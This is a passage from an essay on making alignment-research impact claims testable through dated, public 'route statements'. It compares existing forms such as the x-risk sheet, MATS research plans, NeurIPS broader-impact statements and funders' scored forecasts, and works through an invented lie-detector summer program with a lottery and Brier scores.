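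The biggest difference is that the painkiller trial has a control group. If 40 patients on the painkiller sleep better, the placebo group shows how many would have slept better anyway. If nine students enter AI safety after working on the lie detector, there is no second group to show how many would have entered without it. A team can sometimes create one. If a summer program has 40 suitable applicants for 20 places, it could fill the places by lottery and ask all 40 a year later what they are working on. A large effect on recruitment would probably be visible even in groups this small. But a lottery can't test the claim that a paper changed the opinions of a whole field.

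Medical researchers' distrust of unplanned results also applies only partly to impact. An unexpected improvement in sleep is suspect mainly because chance easily produces such differences. If students entered the field because of a project, that impact is real even if nobody planned it, and only the forecast that the next project will recruit as many needs a new test.

A dated route statement, written before the research begins to explain how it is expected to have impact, would at least give critics a plan to compare with the final report, but the comparison would take time. COMPare took up to seven hours to check a trial whose outcomes were already numbers in a table. Checking a claim about influence on regulators would take much longer, since an investigator would have to interview the officials. Few funders would pay for that on every grant, but they could check a few grants chosen at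 random and tell all applicants beforehand that theirs might be selected.

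## Stating the intended route before the research begins

A route statement is useful to a critic only if it could turn out to be wrong. It needs a date, the steps from the research to a better outcome, and a result that would make the team give up its claim. It should also include the team's real reason for choosing the project, so that nobody can supply a better one later. Researchers and funders already write several documents that contain some of this information.

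### What researchers already write down

Hendrycks and Mazeika's "x-risk sheet" is a 15-item questionnaire for safety papers. Authors say how their work is intended to reduce existential risk, which hazards it affects directly, and which "diffuse" factors it affects indirectly. They also have to name a way the work could hasten dangerous capabilities, which Nanda's longlist didn't require. Some items are checkboxes for weaknesses, such as a method that reduces performance so much that competing companies would be tempted to skip it.

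The sheet has no space for dates, probabilities or later checks. Its notes suggest, but don't require, that authors say "what it would take to change your mind". The sheet that Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in for the image-classifier paper answers a likely objection but names no result that would change their minds. Authors fill in the sheet for a finished paper, when they already know how the research turned out.

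Mentoring programs ask researchers to state their intended route a little earlier. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS required every participant to submit a research plan halfway through the ten-week research phase. The plan had to describe a threat from AI, a theory of change for reducing it, and a project that would carry out the theory. Ten former participants graded the plans, giving up to 20 points for the threat and up to 40 for each of the other two parts. The median total was 76 out of 100.

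MATS designed the assignment around the Long-Term Future Fund's application form, and many participants reused parts of their plans when they applied there. Of the 42 who applied, 30 received funding. This helped people starting a career, but it also means the plans were written partly to persuade a funder.

The plans' scores don't seem to predict much about the research that follows. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, an unsigned analysis of three later groups, compares the scores with mentors' ratings of the people who wrote the plans. The correlation was 0.23 in the first group, 0.11 in the next and 0.06 in the most recent. Even in the first group, the scores account for only about 5% of the variation in ratings. The scores had almost no relation to whether people later published anything. The analysis recommends keeping the plans as a "forcing function", something that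 makes people think, but not as a measure of quality.

This recommendation seems sensible, although the mentors' ratings are imprecise too. According to MATS (2026), mentors tend to rate a person either well or badly on everything. Neither analysis compares the steps in the plans with what happened, so a plan could have come true in every detail and still count as a poor predictor.

NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, ran a much larger experiment in 2020, when it required every paper to discuss its broader impact, both good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, though the one in the paper that introduced GPT-3 had 4,337. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". Authors wrote more about benefits than harms.

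Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors had thought hard about possible harms, but that authors generally had little incentive to do so and some incentive to downplay them. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) cites a survey of 50 researchers. Respondents saw the broader impact statement as a burden, and most had spent less than two hours on it. NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021 and instead used a checklist to ask authors whether they had discussed negative impacts.

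The statements came with finished papers, so they are poor evidence of why anyone began the research. Asking people about work they are still choosing or doing can be more revealing. Before the 2023 workshop behind *Impact stories for model internals*, a few AI safety researchers told the organizer which use of interpretability excited them most. One chose understanding threats from AI, another editing models, and another auditing. Two of the answers surprised the organizer, who had assumed that people in the field mostly cared about auditing and supervision. The researchers evidently had their own reasons, which their colleagues didn't know about.

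### Forecasts, cruxes and the publication test

Funders have gone further than researchers in checking their own expectations. Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* says the organization began this practice in early 2016. Staff who recommend a grant can fill in a table with a predicted event, its probability and a date, leaving a column blank for the result. One forecast gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 1, 2018.

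*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports on 2,850 of these forecasts, 743 of which staff had judged true or false. Open Philanthropy's staff had a Brier score of 0.217. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, which Rastogi and colleagues also used for authors' predictions. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

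Their probabilities were mostly about right on average, except for events they considered at least 90% likely. Those happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of them. Staff were much worse at telling which events would happen and which wouldn't. Luke Muehlhauser, who also worked there, suspected that telling them apart takes research into each question, whereas staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

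The person who made a forecast usually scored it too, and could give themselves the benefit of the doubt. Someone who wants a grant approved also has a reason to write 95% when they believe 75%.

GiveWell, which recommends grants for health programs in poor countries, publishes its forecasts on its grant pages, so outsiders can check them. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 forecasts with known results, out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Likely events happened a little less often than GiveWell had forecast, and unlikely events a little more often. For example, GiveWell gave some events a 10% to 20% chance, and 25% of them happened.

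GiveWell couldn't score some of its forecasts on time. In January 2022 it gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 it would rate a program for treating drinking water at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. In April 2023 it didn't have enough new data to update the estimate.

Individuals can commit themselves in public without a funder. In *What just happened?*, Ngo asks people who make complicated decisions to publish their cruxes, the beliefs on which a decision rests. If events later disprove those beliefs, he wants them to admit it or say openly that the decision now rests on something else. He asks this of individuals because nobody in particular is accountable for a group statement. Ngo argues that if Dario Amodei had publicly discussed an intention to keep Anthropic from advancing capabilities, other people could have responded more easily when the company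 began to advance them.

Ngo's example of a crux is his own standard for good research, which is that people of integrity should pursue deep understanding. Readers can check whether he keeps to this standard or explains any change. But he doesn't name an event that would show the standard is wrong, so it is a promise about his conduct rather than a forecast of impact.

Marks, the Anthropic team lead, suggested a quicker test in reply to Ngo: "How would I feel about my research being published?" Someone who would be glad for every AI developer to have the work is probably not doing it mainly to help one company win. Marks then volunteered that the team had recently been publishing less of its work. Some of it was dull, some involved Anthropic's private training methods, and some would make models more commercially valuable, so publishing it would mean arguing with colleagues. Ngo thought these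 difficulties were closely related to what was wrong with the approach.

The publication test is good at exposing a commercial motive, but it doesn't help with research that speeds up every company equally. Christiano and his colleagues published their work on RLHF, so it passes the test whether or not it did more good than harm. Marks accepts that people who pass can still be rationalizing in other ways.

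| Existing form | When do people write it? | Is it public? | Does anyone check it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-risk sheet | With a finished paper; no space for a date | If the authors publish it | No |
| MATS research plan | Halfway through the research, by a deadline | Former participants grade it for the program | Analysts compared the grades with later results, but not the plans' own claims |
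| NeurIPS statement | With a finished paper, so it has a date | Yes, for accepted papers | No |
| Open Philanthropy's forecasts | Before the grant, with dates | Only overall results and some examples | Yes, usually the forecaster |
| GiveWell's forecasts | Before the grant, with dates | Yes | Yes, GiveWell |
| Published cruxes | Before the decision, ideally with a date | Yes | Only if the author or readers return to them |
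| Publication test | At any time, with no record | No | No |

Only GiveWell's forecasts are dated, public and regularly checked. They concern health grants and record what GiveWell expected to happen, not why a charity chose its program. A statement of the intended route for alignment research would also have to explain why the researchers chose their project.

### A route statement for the lie detector

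Suppose the lie-detector team plans a summer program for beginners. It has money for 20 students and expects the program to do more good by bringing people into AI safety than by producing a good detector. Its route statement might look like this.

| Entry | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Date | January 15, 2027, before applications open. The funder publishes the statement the same day. |
| Reason for the choice | The team already had the code and likes the puzzle. It thought of the training benefit a month after choosing the project. |
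| Main route | Bringing in people who would otherwise have done other work. The team attributes 70% of the expected value to this and 30% to the detector. |
| Steps | Suitable people apply. A lottery picks 20 of them, who spend ten weeks building and testing detectors. More of these 20 go into AI safety than of the applicants who lost the lottery. They stay and do useful work. |
| Greatest doubt | Keen applicants may go into AI safety whether or not they get a place. |
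| Result that would end the claim | On October 1, 2028, the number of students working in AI safety is at most one higher than the number among 20 applicants who lost the lottery. |
| What the team would do instead | Close the program, give its teaching material to an existing course, and continue with the detector only if it has passed its own test. |
| Who checks | A named researcher outside the team, whom the funder pays to contact all 40 people. |
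| Publication | The team will publish its code and would be glad for any AI developer to use it. |

The statement also includes five forecasts. In the next table, an outsider who read the plan in January makes the same forecasts. The team and the results are both invented.

| Forecast | Date | Team | Outsider | Did it happen? | Team's squared gap | Outsider's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
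| At least 40 suitable people apply | May 1, 2027 | 90% | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| At least 15 of the 20 students finish a written project | October 1, 2027 | 80% | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| The detector catches 80% of lies in an independent test and wrongly flags at most 5% of true statements | December 31, 2027 | 30% | 10% | No | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| At least eight students work in AI safety | October 1, 2028 | 70% | 50% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.25 |
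| At least four more students than lottery losers work in AI safety | October 1, 2028 | 60% | 20% | No | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Brier score (average) | | | | | 0.12 | 0.07 |

In October 2028, nine of the students work in AI safety, and so do eight of the 20 people who lost the lottery. Because of its route statement, the team has to stop claiming that the program recruits people. Without the statement, it could have reported nine recruits and applied for another year's money. The team also can't say it chose the project for the training, because it wrote in January 2027 that training wasn't the reason.

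The team's Brier score of 0.12 is much better than the 0.25 it would have received by always forecasting 50%. Part of that advantage comes from two easy forecasts, about applications and finished projects. On the most important question, whether the program changes careers, the team's forecast scored worse than 50% would have. A good average doesn't mean the project worked, so a funder should look at each forecast separately and compare it with an outsider's.

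With only 20 people in each group, the result could also be bad luck. If 40% of applicants would go into AI safety anyway, a program that really added five people would show a lead of one or less about 13% of the time. A useless program would show a lead of four or more about equally often. The team could reduce both risks by repeating the lottery the next summer, but the statement would have to include this plan. If the team asks for a second try only after seeing a bad result, it is again searching for a more favorable test.

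### Research without a use in mind

Exploratory researchers can enter "no known use yet" on the line for the main route. Ngo and Shah would object that these researchers can't fill in the line without inventing something, but this entry requires no invention. It also protects a team that finds a use later, since nobody can accuse it of having hidden its original purpose.

Such a team can still write down a question. In 2015 Nate Soares described some of MIRI's research as a search for what people still couldn't solve if the alignment problem were far simpler. In its route statement, a team doing research like this could name one such puzzle, describe what a partial answer would look like, and set a date for deciding whether to continue. A team with more practical aims could name the next thing it hopes to be able to do with a model, much as Google DeepMind's interpretability team does with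 its proxy tasks.

It's less clear that applicants would dare to leave the main route blank. NeurIPS told researchers that they could write "not applicable" for very theoretical papers, but 75% of the papers in its theory category included some discussion of impact anyway. Some of those researchers no doubt had something to say. But some British academics who could skip their Pathways to Impact statement didn't trust reviewers to forgive them for it, and alignment researchers might not either.

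A funder could set aside a fixed share of its money, perhaps a fifth, for exploratory work. Applicants for this share would compete only with each other, on the quality of their questions and their past research, so they would gain nothing by inventing a use for their work. Because the share is fixed, a team with a weak plan would still face competition if it called its project exploratory.

### Vague promises and easy targets

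Teams might also write entries that mean very little, such as "strengthen the field by 2029". In their example sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika list safety culture among the things a paper improves, without saying whose culture would change or how anyone could tell. The funder can catch many such entries by showing each entry to two outsiders, describing a few possible results, and asking which would count as success. If the outsiders disagree, the team has to rewrite the entry.

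Even subjective judgments can be forecast. Open Philanthropy's staff once gave a 75% chance that an expert they trusted would consider a grantee's work "very good" after two years. The expert's verdict is still subjective, but it comes from someone other than the grantee or the forecaster.

A precise entry creates a different problem, because people can aim for the listed sign instead of the goal behind it. If a funder counts students who take jobs in AI safety, a team can admit students who already have job offers. MATS's 2026 application form shows how this might happen with a theory of change. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes a score from 0 to 100 for how closely an applicant's ranking of AI risks matched a reference ranking. An applicant who learned the reference ranking could copy it without agreeing with it. MATS calls the score a cheap and effective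 screen, but warns against trusting it blindly.

The lottery in the lie-detector program makes this harder, since any applicants with job offers would be about as likely to lose as to win. A funder could also choose one sign itself and not tell the team which one until the end. It should avoid paying teams per recruit, which would give them a strong incentive to count generously.

Teams can also exaggerate their probabilities. The Brier score discourages this to some extent. Suppose a team privately thinks an event is 60% likely but writes down a probability *q*. Its expected squared gap is

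0.6(1 − *q*)² + 0.4*q*² = (*q* − 0.6)² + 0.24,

which is smallest when *q* is 0.6. So the team gets the best expected score, 0.24, by being honest. If it writes 90%, its expected score is 0.33.

A poor forecasting score matters little to a team if an inflated forecast wins it a $200,000 grant. The team has a reason to forecast honestly only if the funder checks its old scores when it applies again and compares its new forecasts with those of an outsider who has nothing to gain. A first-time applicant has no old scores, so the funder would have to rely on the outsider's forecasts.

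### Benefits that arrive too late

Some benefits will take longer to appear than any funder is willing to wait. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn from old forecasts of events at least ten years away. He found it difficult to learn much because many forecasts were too imprecise to judge, and even for the precise ones it could be hard to find out what had happened.

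About half of the forecasts by Open Philanthropy's staff had horizons of two years or less, and only 13% had horizons of four years or more. The longer forecasts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but Prieto thought staff might have attempted distant forecasts only when the question was fairly easy. The results therefore offer little reassurance to a team that hopes to influence a law in 2035.

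Researchers can still test the early steps of a stated route. Suppose a route has three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, so the whole route has a 34% chance. If the first two steps succeed, the chance rises to 70%, and if either fails, the route fails. The funder learns a lot in both cases, perhaps within two years. But the last step will still be untested, and the team shouldn't describe its early successes as a test of that step.

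The statement should also say what happens if the data are late, as GiveWell's were. The simplest rule is that the team may publicly postpone a forecast once. If the team still can't score the forecast at the new date, it counts as a failure for the claim.

### Plans that should stay private

A few plans would do harm if published. For example, a detailed route statement could have revealed the ideas that MIRI kept secret. A team in that position could give its statement to its funder in confidence and publish only a hash, which would later prove that the statement existed.

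Extra writing, which put one of Ngo's readers off hashing ideas, is less of an objection here because the team has to write the statement anyway. The greater danger is that a team could publish hashes of ten different statements and later reveal only the one that came true. A funder can prevent this by accepting only one hash per grant.

Teams should also say why they want secrecy. They have a good reason if sharing an idea would help anyone build dangerous AI. A company may have good reason to hide a method that would help a competitor sell a better chatbot, but that isn't a good reason for people who want to know whether the work makes AI safer.

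Secrecy is seldom a good reason not to state an indirect impact claim in advance. A project can't show outsiders that a problem is serious if they never hear about the project. Even if the lie-detector team had to hide how its detector works, it could still publish how many people it expected to recruit.

### How a funder could test the idea

Even if all these replies are correct, route statements could still be a waste of time. Prieto hoped that forecasting would help Open Philanthropy choose better grants, but reported only how accurate the forecasts were. A funder could run a trial to find out whether route statements improve its choices.

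Suppose 200 teams apply in a round, and each submits a route statement with an ordinary proposal. The funder randomly divides its reviewers into two panels, only one of which sees the route statements, and each panel chooses 60 projects. If the panels agree on 40 projects, each will also have chosen 20 that the other rejected, and the funder funds all 80.

The 40 projects that both panels chose can't show which panel judged better, so the comparison depends on the 40 they disagreed about. Three years later, outside assessors decide which of these succeeded, without knowing which panel chose which project. The funder has to define success before the trial begins. It might count a project as a success if other researchers used its result, or if it brought in people who would otherwise have done something else. It shouldn't measure success by how many of a team's own forecasts came true, because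 the panel that saw them could then win by choosing teams with easy forecasts.

One round would probably be too small. Suppose 50% of the projects chosen with route statements succeed, compared with 30% of those chosen without them. With 20 projects on each side, the chance of finding a statistically significant difference would be only about one in four. Five rounds would put 100 projects on each side and raise that chance to a little over 80%. At $50,000 a grant, funding 80 projects instead of 60 costs an extra $1 million a round. Coefficient Giving could afford this, but most alignment funders are much smaller and would have to run the trial together.

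The same grants could test whether publishing the statements deters teams from changing their purpose without declaring it. The funder would publish a randomly chosen half of the statements at once and warn those teams that an outsider would compare their final reports with their statements. It would keep the other half sealed until the end. The outsider would then count undeclared changes of purpose in both halves. If they were equally common, publication would seem to do little to prevent them, though it would still help critics to detect them.

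This trial can't show whether writing a statement helps a team think, since every team writes one. A mentoring program could test part of that more cheaply. MATS now takes about 120 people at a time, so it could randomly assign half to write their research plans in the first week and the rest to write them halfway through, then compare how quickly each half dropped projects that weren't working.

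A good route statement might take each team a day or two to write, or roughly one to two working years in total for 200 applicants. The funder should therefore write a route statement for its own trial. For example, it could commit to dropping the requirement unless, after five rounds, the panel that saw the statements picks successful projects at least ten percentage points more often than the panel that did not.
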